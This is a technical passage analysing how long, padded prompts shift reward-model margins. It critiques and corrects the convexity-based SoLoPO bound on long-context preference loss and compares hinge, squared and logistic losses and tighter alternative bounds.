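Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are short and half are long, and the answers are equally good in both halves. Scores within each half are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the long context lowers every score in its half by 0.5, short prompts will supply about 64% of the answers in the top 30%. Accuracy on preference pairs would not reveal this bias.

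Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much such constants matter in *Poolwise*, but did not vary the context length. From 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each, they kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change how answers to the same prompt rank, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Selecting by raw score had beaten random selection by 0.37 to 0.50 points, so for some models the subtraction removed most of the benefit.

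The constants in raw scores evidently carry useful information, even in the three models trained only on preference pairs, whose loss ignores them. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who already pool scores across prompts. But the constants may not stay informative when some prompts are a hundred times longer than others, because the ranking loss does not constrain them.

A developer who needs scores that are comparable across prompts can have people rate each answer on a fixed scale, then train on those ratings instead of on rankings within a prompt. A regression loss on the ratings penalises the model for getting the average rating of a prompt's answers wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without this part of the loss. At 1.7B parameters, the model trained without it ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected answers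 rated 0.118 points lower.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. Labellers could therefore compare an answer to a short prompt with an answer to a long one, which would tie the two constants together. The paper also shows that, if rewards follow normal distributions, the expected difference in reward is larger between answers to different prompts, which should make the better answer easier to identify. But these comparisons would be expensive, because labellers would have to read tens of thousands of tokens. Reward alignment, a training term that pushes δ(y) towards zero, ties the constants together without new labels.

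### Hinge and squared losses

Some training methods replace the logistic function with another function of the margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, SLiC and IPO as one method with three different losses. DPO uses the logistic loss. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin passes a threshold, and IPO uses the squared distance between the margin and a target. All three losses approximate the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, but they respond very differently to a longer context.

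The table applies them to the example. "Push" is the strength with which the loss widens the margin, and a negative push narrows it.

| Loss | Formula | Loss, short (m = 2) | Loss, long (m = 1.2) | Push, short | Push, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.127 | 0.263 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Logistic, target margin 1 | log(1 + e^(1−m)) | 0.313 | 0.598 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Hinge, threshold 1 | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
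| Hinge, threshold 3 | max(0, 3 − m) | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, target 1 | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0.04 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Squared, target 5 | (m − 5)² | 9 | 14.44 | 6 | 7.6 |

With a threshold of 1, the hinge loss is zero for both pairs. The margin is 40% smaller in the longer context, but it still exceeds the threshold, so neither pair contributes to training. With a threshold of 3, the loss is higher for the long pair, but both pairs have the same gradient with respect to the margin, so the long pair gets no extra weight.

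With a target of 1, the squared loss falls from 1 to 0.04 because the longer context moves the margin closer to the target. In a mixed batch, the short pair would dominate and push the margin down. With a target of 5, the loss rises. In this example, the loss falls for any target below 1.6, which is halfway between the two margins, and rises for any target above it. *Cal-DPO* (2024) writes IPO's target as 1/(2β), where the margin is a difference of log-ratios not yet multiplied by β. A target of 1 then corresponds to β = 0.5 and a target of 5 to β = 0.1.

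A change in the loss between lengths is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which loss was used. Accuracy is the same in every row of the table because the model ranks the two answers correctly at both lengths. A developer who wants to know whether padding weakens a reward model's judgement can learn more from the margins than from any of these losses.

Tang, Guo and colleagues note that when a model can separate all the chosen answers from the rejected ones, continued training with the logistic loss pushes the margins towards infinity, while with the hinge and squared losses the margins stop at a finite size. A policy trained on short pairs with the logistic loss might therefore have wide margins on those pairs, which could shrink further before the order flips. But a wider margin protects the order only if the shifts don't grow with it. If every reward doubles, the margins and the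 shifts both double, and the same pairs flip.

### Rewards divided by answer length

SimPO combines its length-normalised reward with the logistic loss and a target margin, as in the second row of the table. The normalisation uses the length of the answer, which stays the same when the context grows, so it doesn't correct for a long prompt. But it does affect how much the reward shifts when an answer becomes less probable.

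With β = 2, the example could arise if the chosen answer's average log-probability per token falls from −1.0 to −1.5 as the context grows, and the rejected answer's falls from −2.0 to −2.1. The rewards, β times these averages, are then −2 and −4 with the short prompt, and −3 and −4.2 with the long one. All are negative, as SimPO rewards must be, but the margins are again 2 and 1.2.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trains on summaries of Reddit posts and applies SLiC's hinge loss to the log-probability of the whole answer, with a threshold of 1. If the chosen answer has 60 tokens and the rejected one 20, the totals are −60 and −40 given the short prompt, and −90 and −42 given the long one. The rejected answer scores higher with both prompts because the chosen answer is longer and so has more token probabilities to multiply together. As the margin goes from −20 to −48, the hinge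 loss rises from 21 to 49.

When rewards use total log-probabilities, a context effect that is the same for every token can look like a change in preference. If padding lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the 60-token answer loses 6 and the 20-token answer loses 2, so the unnormalised margin falls by 4. SimPO averages over tokens, so with β = 2 both rewards fall by 0.2 and the loss stays the same. DPO also uses totals, but it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, so an effect that is equally strong in the trained and reference policies cancels.

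### Do margins shrink in practice?

Sun and colleagues assume that preferences are harder to tell apart in long contexts, which they need for a proof about the long-context loss. Formally, they assume that the probability of preferring y_w to y_l is no higher given x_long than given x_short. Because the logistic function is increasing, this means that the margin is no larger given x_long than given x_short, or equivalently that δ(y_w) ≤ δ(y_l).

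They tested it on an implicit reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on contexts of 1K tokens and used the result as the judge, with the original model as the reference policy. The reference policy wrote pairs of answers to prompts of 4K tokens. Sun and colleagues then extended the contexts to between 8K and 32K tokens and counted how often the margin shrank or stayed equal:

| Length of long context | 8K | 12K | 16K | 20K | 24K | 28K | 32K |
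|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin no larger than at 4K (%) | 80.6 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 90.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Pairs, if the sample was 103 | 83 | 89 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 98 | 97 |

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but all seven percentages match whole-number counts out of 103. If there were 103 pairs, the standard error is about 4 points at 8K and 2 points at 32K. If padding had only moved the margins up and down at random, about half would have shrunk, so the effect is clearly real for this judge. The small differences beyond 16K could easily be chance.

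It is much less clear how far the result extends to other judges. Sun and colleagues say they wanted a judge that had some ability to score answers but was still "susceptible to noise", so that it would meet the preconditions of their assumption. A judge trained at 1K tokens suits that purpose, but it makes the test easy to pass. The margins may have shrunk because 32K tokens is so far from the training length, in which case a judge trained on long contexts might do much better. The test also provides no direct evidence about discriminative reward models.

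The assumption concerns an ideal reward, which nobody can observe. If the added text is truly irrelevant, an ideal judge should ignore it, so the two probabilities should be equal and the assumption holds trivially. The assumption is informative only for imperfect judges, and for them it is a tendency with exceptions. In the count above, the margin grew for 20 of the 103 pairs at 8K and for 6 at 32K.

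The percentages also don't show how large the changes are. A margin that falls from 2 to 1.9 counts the same as one that falls from 2 to −3, so the test could be consistent with almost no loss of accuracy or with a collapse. Counting how many pairs changed order would have been more useful in practice and required no further computation.

### Why sampled answers lose probability

Sun and colleagues also checked the probabilities of individual answers. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 100 preference pairs from 1K-token contexts, then extended the contexts to eight lengths from 4K to 32K tokens. At all eight lengths, no answer, chosen or rejected, was more probable given the long context than given the short one.

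A result of 100% looks like strong evidence that long contexts confuse the model, but the sampling makes it likely in any case. The answers came from the model's own distribution given x_short, and a model tends to write what it considers probable. Averaged over such answers, the fall in log-probability is

E[log π(y|x_short) − log π(y|x_long)] = KL(π(·|x_short) || π(·|x_long)) ≥ 0

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability of a model's answers stays the same or falls when the prompt they were written from is replaced with any other, even a better one. If the model had written the answers from the long contexts instead, their log-probability would on average have been lower given the short ones.

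Sun and colleagues infer from this that a sampled answer is more likely than not to lose probability, which doesn't quite follow. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with probabilities of 40% and 60% given the short prompt and 30% and 70% given the long one. Given the short prompt, the model writes the second answer 60% of the time, and that answer gains probability. The average change in log probability is still negative, because the first answer's log probability falls by more than the second's rises. Large gains are rare for any model, since at most one sampled answer in ten can be ten or more times as probable given the long prompt.

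With answers of realistic length, though, a uniform result is unsurprising. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small average losses add up while random gains and losses partly cancel. If log-probability falls by 0.05 per token on average, it falls by 10 over a 200-token answer, which makes the answer about 22,000 times less probable. Gains on a few tokens would rarely outweigh that.

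The check can't show that margins shrink. For SimPO with this model as the policy, it implies that neither answer's reward rises, but the change in margin depends on which reward falls further. For DPO, the rewards could move either way, because DPO subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, which also falls. Sun and colleagues had the log-probabilities needed to compare the size of the fall for chosen and rejected answers, but they report only the direction.

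## What upper bound does convexity give on the long-context loss?

Convexity bounds the long-context loss by one third of a rescaled short-context loss, plus a constant and a term that grows with the reward shift. Sun and colleagues published this result at ICLR 2026 as the theoretical basis of SoLoPO. The approach works, but for ordinary labelled pairs the shift term in their logistic bound is half as large as it should be. Even with this corrected, the constant is so large that the bound can't guarantee that a reward model does better than guessing on long prompts.

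The result applies to any model that gives each answer a number, so it covers discriminative reward models and implicit rewards alike.

### Convex losses and Jensen's inequality

Sun and colleagues write the loss on a preference pair with margin m as

f(η · (m − γ))

For DPO, SimPO and ORPO, f is the logistic function log(1 + e^(−z)). The factor η rescales the margin (it is not a learning rate here), and γ is the target margin. Setting η = 1 and γ = 0 gives the ordinary logistic ranking loss.

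A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Its value at the average of several inputs is therefore never more than the average of its values at those inputs, which is Jensen's inequality. For example, margins of 2 and −2 average to 0, where the logistic loss is 0.69. The losses at the two margins are 0.13 and 2.13, which average to 1.13.

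### Splitting the long margin into three differences

The derivation starts from the earlier identity for the long margin, with its terms in a different order:

m_long = δ(y_w) + m_short − δ(y_l)

Each of the three terms is a difference between two rewards. Jensen's inequality is about averages, but this is a sum. The sum of three numbers equals the average of the same numbers multiplied by 3, which is where the factor of 3 on the rewards comes from. The target margin needs no such factor, because three copies of γ average to γ:

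η(m_long − γ) = (1/3) · [η(3δ(y_w) − γ) + η(3m_short − γ) + η(−3δ(y_l) − γ)]

Applying f to both sides and using Jensen's inequality with weights of one third gives Lemma 1:

f(η(m_long − γ)) ≤ (1/3) · [f(η(3δ(y_w) − γ)) + f(η(3m_short − γ)) + f(η(−3δ(y_l) − γ))]

The middle term is an ordinary short-context loss with scale 3η and target margin γ/3, because η(3m − γ) = 3η(m − γ/3).

Lemma 1 would hold even if x_short and x_long were about unrelated subjects, because the proof uses only algebra and convexity. The irrelevance of the added text still matters, because it makes a small reward shift desirable. If the short prompt omits an amendment to a contract, a judge that ignores the amendment in the long prompt may have no reward shift. The lemma then correctly bounds the judge's loss on the given labels, but those labels may be wrong.

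### Theorem 1 and the logistic case

Theorem 1 averages Lemma 1 over a dataset and replaces the two shift terms with a single function s of the size of the shift. Write L_long(η, γ) for the average long-context loss with scale η and target margin γ, and L_short for the short-context one. The theorem is then

L_long(η, γ) ≤ (1/3) · [L_short(3η, γ/3) + E s(3η|δ(y)|)]

where y ranges over both chosen and rejected answers. The function s has to be large enough to cover two losses at once. For every number z, the proof needs

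f(z − ηγ) + f(−z − ηγ) ≤ s(|z|)

Sun and colleagues introduce s to measure the distance between an answer's rewards given the two prompts. This measure has to cover positive and negative values of z because a reward may rise or fall when the context grows.

For the logistic loss, one can find s by taking the two terms separately. If b is zero or positive, 1 + e^(a+b) is at most e^b · (1 + e^a). Taking logarithms with a = ηγ and b = |z| shows that each term is at most |z| + log(1 + e^(ηγ)). The proof by Sun and colleagues gets a smaller total by noting that z and −z can't both be negative, so only one of the two terms grows with |z|:

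s(|z|) = |z| + 2 log(1 + e^(ηγ))

Putting this into Theorem 1 cancels the 3 on the shift against the one third in front. The result is their Proposition 2:

L_long(η, γ) ≤ (1/3) · L_short(3η, γ/3) + η · E|δ(y)| + (2/3) · log(1 + e^(ηγ))

The rescaled short loss does little to loosen the bound. When γ = 0, one third of it never exceeds the ordinary short loss with the same η. With η = 1, a pair with margin 2 contributes less than 0.001 to the bound, although its ordinary loss is 0.127. A pair with margin −2 contributes 2.00, and its ordinary loss is 2.13.

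### The bound on a single pair

The example below uses the pair whose rewards go from 2 and 0 with the short prompt to 1.5 and 0.3 with the long one, with η = 1 and γ = 0. The numbers that follow are not from Sun and colleagues, whose paper doesn't work through an example.

The chosen answer's shift is −0.5, the short margin is 2, and the rejected answer's shift with its sign reversed is −0.3. Multiplied by 3, these become −1.5, 6 and −0.9. Their logistic losses are 1.701, 0.002 and 1.241, which average to 0.98. The true long-context loss is 0.263, well below this upper bound from Lemma 1.

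If neither reward shifts, the long margin is still 2 and the true loss is 0.127, but Lemma 1 gives a bound of (0.693 + 0.002 + 0.693)/3, or about 0.46. Each zero shift still adds 0.693, the logistic loss at zero, to the sum. The same happens at a compression rate of 100%, even though the long-context loss then equals the short-context loss.

For a strictly convex loss such as the logistic, Jensen's inequality holds with equality only when the three averaged numbers are equal. Here, the long context would have to raise the chosen answer's reward by 2 and lower the rejected answer's by 2, tripling the margin. The bound is therefore tight when padding makes a correctly ranked pair much easier to judge, but Sun and colleagues assume the opposite. If padding shrinks the margin of a correctly ranked pair, the bound cannot be exact.

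### Can the bound guarantee accuracy?

Sun and colleagues write that the bound "provides formal guarantees" that training on short contexts can in theory preserve robust long-context performance. This claim is too strong if performance means ranking answers correctly.

With γ = 0 and η = 1, a pair in the wrong order has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of L implies that at most a fraction L/0.693 of pairs are in the wrong order. But the bound in Proposition 2 can't fall below its constant of 0.462, which is two thirds of 0.693. Even with perfect short-context ranking and no reward shift, the bound therefore allows up to two thirds of long-context pairs to be in the wrong order, whereas random guessing would get half of them wrong.

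Changing the target margin doesn't help. The loss on a misranked pair is then at least log(1 + e^(ηγ)), and the constant in the bound is again two thirds of that value.

The bound in Proposition 2 also increases when the long context shifts the rewards of both answers by the same amount, even though such a shift does not increase the loss. If the long context lowers both rewards by 100, the bound rises by 100.

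The theorem can still be useful for designing a training method. The constant doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and a developer can minimise the other two terms. But minimising a loose bound doesn't necessarily minimise the loss itself, so the case for reward alignment has to rest mostly on experiments.

### Can every preference be harder to tell in a long context?

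Sun and colleagues get from Lemma 1 to Theorem 1 by assuming that the probability of preferring y_w is no higher given x_long than given x_short. This assumption has a logical problem if it is applied to all pairs.

Suppose labellers prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time when given the long prompt. If this figure is no higher than the short-context figure, as assumed, the short-context figure for A must be at least 70%. If the assumption also holds for B over A, the short-context figure for B must be at least 30%. The two short-context figures add up to 100%, so they must be exactly 70% and 30%. So if the assumption holds for every pair in both orders, the long-context and short-context figures are equal, and the long context doesn't make preferences any harder to tell apart.

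The assumption has to be limited to pairs in which y_w really is the better answer. The proof uses it to replace long-context preference probabilities with short-context ones. If labellers prefer y_w with probability p_long given the long prompt and p_short given the short one, then

p_long · loss ≤ p_short · loss

This step also requires the loss to be non-negative, which Theorem 1 doesn't state. All the losses that Sun and colleagues list are non-negative, so the omission doesn't affect them.

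Limiting the assumption in this way leaves out wrong labels, and those may become more common as prompts grow. For example, suppose labellers choose the better answer 90% of the time with the short prompt but only 70% of the time with the long one. The reward model has a margin of 2 in favour of the better answer at both lengths, and its rewards don't shift. Counting all the labels, its average long-context loss is 0.7 × 0.127 + 0.3 × 2.127 = 0.727. The right-hand side of Proposition 2 is only 0.663, so the inequality fails although the reward model treats both prompts identically. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation is not in the paper.)

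A developer can avoid the problem by using the same labelled pairs at both lengths. Each example in the SoLoPO training data has a short prompt, a long prompt and one pair of answers with one label. Lemma 1 then applies to each example, and averaging it over the dataset requires no assumption about how hard preferences are to tell apart. That assumption is needed only if the labels or their probabilities depend on prompt length.

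### Where the chosen and rejected answers get mixed up

The proof of Theorem 1 has a more serious gap. With the preference probabilities out of the way, the two shift terms are

E[f(3ηδ(y_w) − ηγ) + f(−3ηδ(y_l) − ηγ)]

The next lines replace y_w and y_l with a single answer y, drawn from all the answers:

E[f(3ηδ(y) − ηγ) + f(−3ηδ(y) − ηγ)]

These expressions are equal if chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution of reward shifts, but they differ in the most harmful case, where padding tends to lower the chosen answer's reward and raise the rejected one's.

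In the example with shifts of −0.5 and +0.3, the two original terms are 1.70 and 1.24, which total 2.94. After the replacement, the totals are 1.90 for the chosen answer and 1.58 for the rejected one, which average only 1.74. The original expression has a large term for each of the two harmful shifts, while the replacement pairs each large term with a small one, since a shift that harms a chosen answer would help a rejected one.

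The repair is to keep the answers separate and apply the logistic inequality to each of them:

L_long(η, γ) ≤ (1/3) · L_short(3η, γ/3) + η · E[|δ(y_w)| + |δ(y_l)|] + (2/3) · log(1 + e^(ηγ))

This bound uses the sum of the two absolute shifts where Proposition 2 uses their mean, so the coefficient on the mean shift is 2η instead of η. The constant stays the same.

The table compares the bounds for a pair with a short margin of 2, again with η = 1 and γ = 0. None of these figures are from the paper.

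| Shift of chosen | Shift of rejected | Long margin | True long loss | Lemma 1 | Proposition 2 | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
| +2 | −2 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2.46 | 4.46 |
| −3 | +3 | −4 | 4.02 | 6.00 | 3.46 | 6.46 |

With shifts of −0.5 and +0.3, the bound in Proposition 2 is lower than the one in Lemma 1, even though it is supposed to follow from the lemma by further upper bounds. It is still above the true loss in this case. With shifts of −3 and +3, it is below the true loss, so Proposition 2 is false for a dataset made up of such pairs.

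The replacement is valid if we read the proof as using y_w and y_l only as names for two answers drawn independently from the same distribution, with the loss weighting each order by the probability that labellers prefer it. Each answer is then equally likely to be in either position. But this reading includes every pair in both orders, so the assumption about preferences can hold only as an equality. The weights for the two orders also add up to one, so averaging over both gives half the usual loss per labelled pair. Converting the result to the usual scale doubles the coefficient on the mean shift, bringing it back to 2η.

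The factor of two matters little in training because SoLoPO multiplies the alignment term by an adjustable weight. A bigger problem is that the repaired bound contains the reward shifts of both answers, while SoLoPO normally aligns only the chosen answer's reward. If the chosen answer's reward doesn't change between the short and long contexts but the rejected answer's rises by 5, a margin of 2 on the short context becomes −3 on the long one, yet the alignment term for the chosen answer is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version of the method that Sun and colleagues recommend.

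### Corrections to the constants

The latest preprint also contains several slips in the constants. The table lists the printed expressions alongside those obtained by substituting into the proof. Here z = 3η|δ| ≥ 0 is the size of the rescaled shift.

| Item | Printed | By substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on s | f(z + γ) + f(−z + γ) ≤ s(z) | f(z − ηγ) + f(−z − ηγ) ≤ s(z) |
| s for the logistic loss | z + 2 log(1 + e^(3γ)) | z + 2 log(1 + e^(ηγ)) |
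| Squared loss, coefficient of the squared shift | 3η² | 6η² |
| Squared loss, constant | (2/3)γ² | (2/3)η²γ² |
| s for the hinge loss in SLiC | z − γ | the larger of z + ηγ and 2ηγ |

The sign of γ in the condition on s matters for losses that fall as the margin grows. With the logistic loss, η = 1 and γ = 1, the printed condition requires s to be at least 0.63 at zero, but the proof requires at least 2.63. Using the printed condition to choose s for a new loss could therefore give a bound that is too low. The s that Sun and colleagues use in Proposition 2 is large enough.

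Sun and colleagues print e^(3γ) in their list of losses and in one line of the proof of Proposition 2, but e^(ηγ) in the proposition itself. With η = 1 and γ = 1, the constant in the bound is 0.88 with e^(ηγ) and 2.03 with e^(3γ). The larger value still gives a valid but looser bound. The two expressions probably differ because γ changes meaning. In the full objectives for DPO and SimPO, Sun and colleagues subtract γ inside the factor of 3, where the theorem has γ/3. If γ there stands for a third of the theorem's γ, then e^(3γ) is correct for η = 1. For DPO in its usual form, γ is zero, so the two expressions agree.

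The entry for the hinge loss, max(0, −z), can't be right near zero. With η = 1 and γ = 1, it gives −1 when the reward doesn't shift, but s should be at least the sum of two non-negative losses. The correct value is 2. The entry for the squared hinge loss, z² − γ², has the same fault.

### Squared losses and other distances

For the squared loss f(z) = z², which IPO uses, Sun and colleagues' argument with the corrected numbers gives

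L_long(η, γ) ≤ (1/3) · L_short(3η, γ/3) + 6η² · E[δ(y)²] + (2/3) · η²γ²

One labelled pair is enough to show that the printed coefficient of 3 is too small. Let η = 1 and γ = 0, let the short margin be 1, and let the long context raise the chosen answer's reward by 1 and lower the rejected one's by 1. The long margin is then 3 and the loss is 9. The short-context term is 3 and the mean squared shift is 1, so a coefficient of 6 makes the bound exactly 9, but the printed coefficient makes it 6, which is below the loss. The printed number is probably a slip, because the full IPO objective in the same paper has a coefficient of 18, which is the result of multiplying the whole bound by 3 when its coefficient is 6.

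When γ = 0, the bound still holds if we treat chosen and rejected answers as interchangeable, because squaring removes the sign of the shift. With a positive target margin, the bound for labelled pairs needs another term, 2η²γ · E[m_short − m_long], which is positive when margins shrink on average. In the running example, with η = 1 and a target margin of 5, this term raises the bound by 8, from 18.0 to 26.0, while the true loss is 14.4.

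When the loss is logistic, Theorem 2 lets a developer measure the reward shift in other ways. Let D₁ be the mean absolute shift between two prompts. If another distance D satisfies D₁ ≤ C₁ · D for a positive constant C₁, η · C₁ · E[D] can replace the shift term in Proposition 2. The root-mean-square shift satisfies this condition with C₁ = 1 because it is never smaller than the mean absolute shift. For shifts of −0.5 and +0.3, the mean absolute shift is 0.40 and the root-mean-square shift is 0.41.

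Theorem 2 follows directly from Proposition 2, so its shift term also needs the factor of two for labelled pairs. Since C₁ · D is never smaller than D₁, changing the distance can't tighten the bound and can only make the shift easier to estimate or to train on.

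## Are there tighter or more general bounds on the error?

An argument simpler than the one from convexity gives a better bound. When padding changes a margin, the logistic loss changes by no more than the margin does, so the long-context loss can exceed the short-context loss by at most the amount that padding reduces the margin. This argument is standard in learning theory, but Sun and colleagues don't use it, and the calculations below are not theirs.

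### A bound from the slope of the loss

At margin m, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) has a slope of −σ(−m), which always lies between −1 and 0. Padding changes the margin by δ(y_w) − δ(y_l). Averaging over pairs gives

L_long ≤ L_short + η · E|δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)|

where both losses have the same scale η and the same target margin. In the running example, the margin falls from 2 to 1.2, so the bound is 0.127 + 0.8 = 0.927. The true loss is 0.263, Lemma 1 gives 0.98, and the repaired version of Proposition 2 gives 1.26.

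If neither reward shifts, the slope bound is exact. A shift common to both answers cancels, as it does in the loss itself. If the long context lowers both rewards by 3, the slope bound stays at the true value of 0.127, while Lemma 1 gives about 3.0. The slope bound is also never looser than the repaired Proposition 2, whatever the target margin. (Jensen's inequality shows that the short loss is at most one third of the rescaled short loss plus the constant, and the difference between two shifts is never larger than the sum of their sizes.)

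A wider margin can't raise the loss, so the bound could count only the pairs whose margin falls. But the version with absolute values doesn't require knowing which answer is better, so a developer can measure |δ(y₁) − δ(y₂)| on unlabelled pairs of answers and add the average to a known short-context loss.

Unlike Proposition 2, this bound can guarantee better ranking than guessing. With η = 1 and no target margin, a misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.693. If the average loss on short-context pairs is 0.127, and padding lowers the average margin by 0.1 without increasing any pair's margin, at most 0.227/0.693 = 33% of long-context pairs are misranked.

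One can also do without a loss function. A pair ends up in the wrong order only if its short margin was small or padding took a lot off it. For any threshold t above zero,

share misranked at x_long ≤ share with m_short ≤ t + share whose margin falls by at least t

For example, if 5% of pairs have a margin of 1 or less given the short prompt, and 8% lose at least 1 from their margin when the prompt is long, at most 13% are misranked given the long prompt. This bound holds for any reward model that outputs numbers, however it was trained, and doubling every reward doesn't change it if the threshold t (1 in this example) doubles too. The published results don't include the last of these shares.

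The slope bound doesn't lead to a training method that needs less compute. Computing the difference between the two shifts requires scoring both answers with the long prompt, and a developer who does that could train on the long-context loss directly. SoLoPO saves compute by aligning only the chosen answer's reward, but no bound can cover that shortcut without an assumption about the rejected answer.

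### Other weights in Jensen's inequality

Lemma 1 gives each of its three terms a weight of one third, but Jensen's inequality allows any positive weights a, b and c that add up to one. With no target margin,

f(η · m_long) ≤ a · f(η · δ(y_w)/a) + b · f(η · m_short/b) + c · f(−η · δ(y_l)/c)

As b tends to one, the middle term becomes the ordinary short-context loss. The other two weights tend to zero, and for the logistic loss a · f(z/a) then tends to 0 if z is positive and to −z if z is negative. The result is

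L_long ≤ L_short + η · E[max(0, −δ(y_w)) + max(0, δ(y_l))]

Only a fall in the chosen answer's reward and a rise in the rejected answer's reward count towards the bound. Both occur in the running example, so the bound is 0.127 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.927, the same as the slope bound.

The best weights for a given pair are proportional to the sizes of the three terms. In the example, the sizes are 0.5, 2 and 0.3, so the weights are 18%, 71% and 11%, and the bound falls to 0.859. The table compares the bounds for a short margin of 2, with η = 1. The slope bound here counts only decreases in the margin.

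| Shift of chosen | Shift of rejected | True long loss | Lemma 1 | Best weights | Weight on short loss near one | Slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.13 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 0.13 |
| −3 | +3 | 4.02 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| +2 | −2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

No choice of weights helps when both rewards fall by 3, because the split into three terms treats the harmful fall in the chosen answer's reward separately from the equal but harmless fall in the other answer's reward. Combining the two shifts into a single term before applying Jensen's inequality cancels their common part.

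### Does a tighter bound improve training?

Sun and colleagues argue that a tighter bound should train a better model. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two different penalties on the rescaled reward shift x, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. One was SoLoPO's usual penalty, s(x) = |x|. The other was |x| + sin(x) + 1, which is never smaller than |x| and so gives a looser bound.

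| Method | LongBenchV1, tighter s | LongBenchV1, looser s | RULER, tighter s | RULER, looser s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.8 | 46.5 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| SimPO | 48.4 | 46.7 | 63.9 | 63.0 |
| ORPO | 49.5 | 46.9 | 65.1 | 62.6 |

The looser penalty lowered nearly every score. The only exception among the separate tasks and lengths was DPO on questions about several documents, where the score rose from 57.6 to 57.8. Sun and colleagues conclude that a looser s tends to worsen performance.

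But the experiment changes the shape of the penalty as well as its tightness. Training depends only on the slope of s, so a penalty of |x| + 1,000 would give a far looser bound and exactly the same model. Adding sin(x) changes the slope for positive x from 1 to 1 + cos(x), which is almost 2 for small shifts, zero at x = π, and 2 again at x = 2π. If most shifts are small, the looser penalty therefore has roughly the same effect as doubling the weight on reward alignment, and Sun and colleagues found elsewhere that this weight affects the scores.

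A fairer test would use a penalty that is tighter than |x| plus its constant. For the logistic loss without a target margin, the smallest s that the theorem allows is

s(x) = |x| + 2 log(1 + e^(−|x|))

At x = 0.5 this penalty equals 1.45, while |x| plus the constant used in Proposition 2 equals 1.89, so it is the tighter bound. But its slope is tanh(x/2), which is only 0.1 at x = 0.2, so it barely penalises small shifts. If tightness is what matters, training with this penalty should work better than training with |x|. It might well work worse, because it does little to remove small shifts. That result would suggest that a steep slope near zero matters more than a tight bound.

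Sun and colleagues illustrate the danger of a loose bound with the function x⁴ − x² and the upper bound x⁴. Minimising the bound gives x = 0, but the function is lowest at about x = ±0.71 (the paper incorrectly says x = 1). The illustration is still sound, but it works because the bound has a different shape from the function.

### Short and long prompts as two domains

A more general approach treats short and long prompts as two sources of data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a classifier that learns from one distribution of data and then has to work on another, such as a spam filter trained on some people's email and used on someone else's. Choosing the better of two answers is also a two-way classification, so their bound applies to any reward model h that picks a winner:

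error_long(h) ≤ error_short(h) + ½ · d + λ

The divergence d is twice the largest possible gap between how often two models from the same class disagree on short pairs and how often they disagree on long ones. The term λ is the lowest total error on short and long pairs that any single model in the class achieves. If no model in the class can judge well at both lengths, λ is large and training on short pairs offers no assurance about long ones.

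A developer would have to measure d, which requires only unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart, where higher accuracy indicates a larger divergence.

This bound is probably uninformative for prompt length. A model that can count tokens can distinguish a prompt of 1,000 tokens from one of 30,000, so a class of large language models probably includes two that agree on every short pair and disagree on every long one. In that case d is 2 and half of it is 1, so the bound shows only that the error is at most 100%.

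Restricting the class doesn't help much in practice. Suppose only the last linear layer can change, and it has 4,096 inputs. Estimating d from samples adds another term to the bound. This term is about 0.47 with ten million unlabelled pairs of each kind, and exceeds 1 with one million.

Padded prompts allow a much better bound, because each long pair has a short counterpart with the same label. The same triangle inequality that Ben-David and colleagues use in their proof then gives

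error_long ≤ error_short + share of verdicts that change with padding

If a reward model gets 10% of short pairs wrong and padding changes 15% of its verdicts, its long-context error is between 5% and 25%. Measuring the share of changed verdicts requires no labels. The bound also applies to generative reward models that only name a winner. An unparseable verdict counts as a change. The bound assumes that the padding is irrelevant.

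A developer with many short preference pairs and a few expensive long ones must decide how much weight to give each kind. Ben-David and colleagues analyse the same choice in general terms, with weight α on the error for the new kind of data (here, long pairs) and 1 − α on the error for the old kind. The mixed error differs from the error on the new data by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so giving long pairs more weight reduces the effect of the difference between short and long. But if there are only 1,000 long pairs, giving them too much weight makes the result sensitive to chance. They found that the best weight depends on the divergence, the size of each dataset and the complexity of the model class. On a sentiment classification task, intermediate weights did better than using only one kind of data or weighting all examples equally.

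### How well do short pairs cover long ones?

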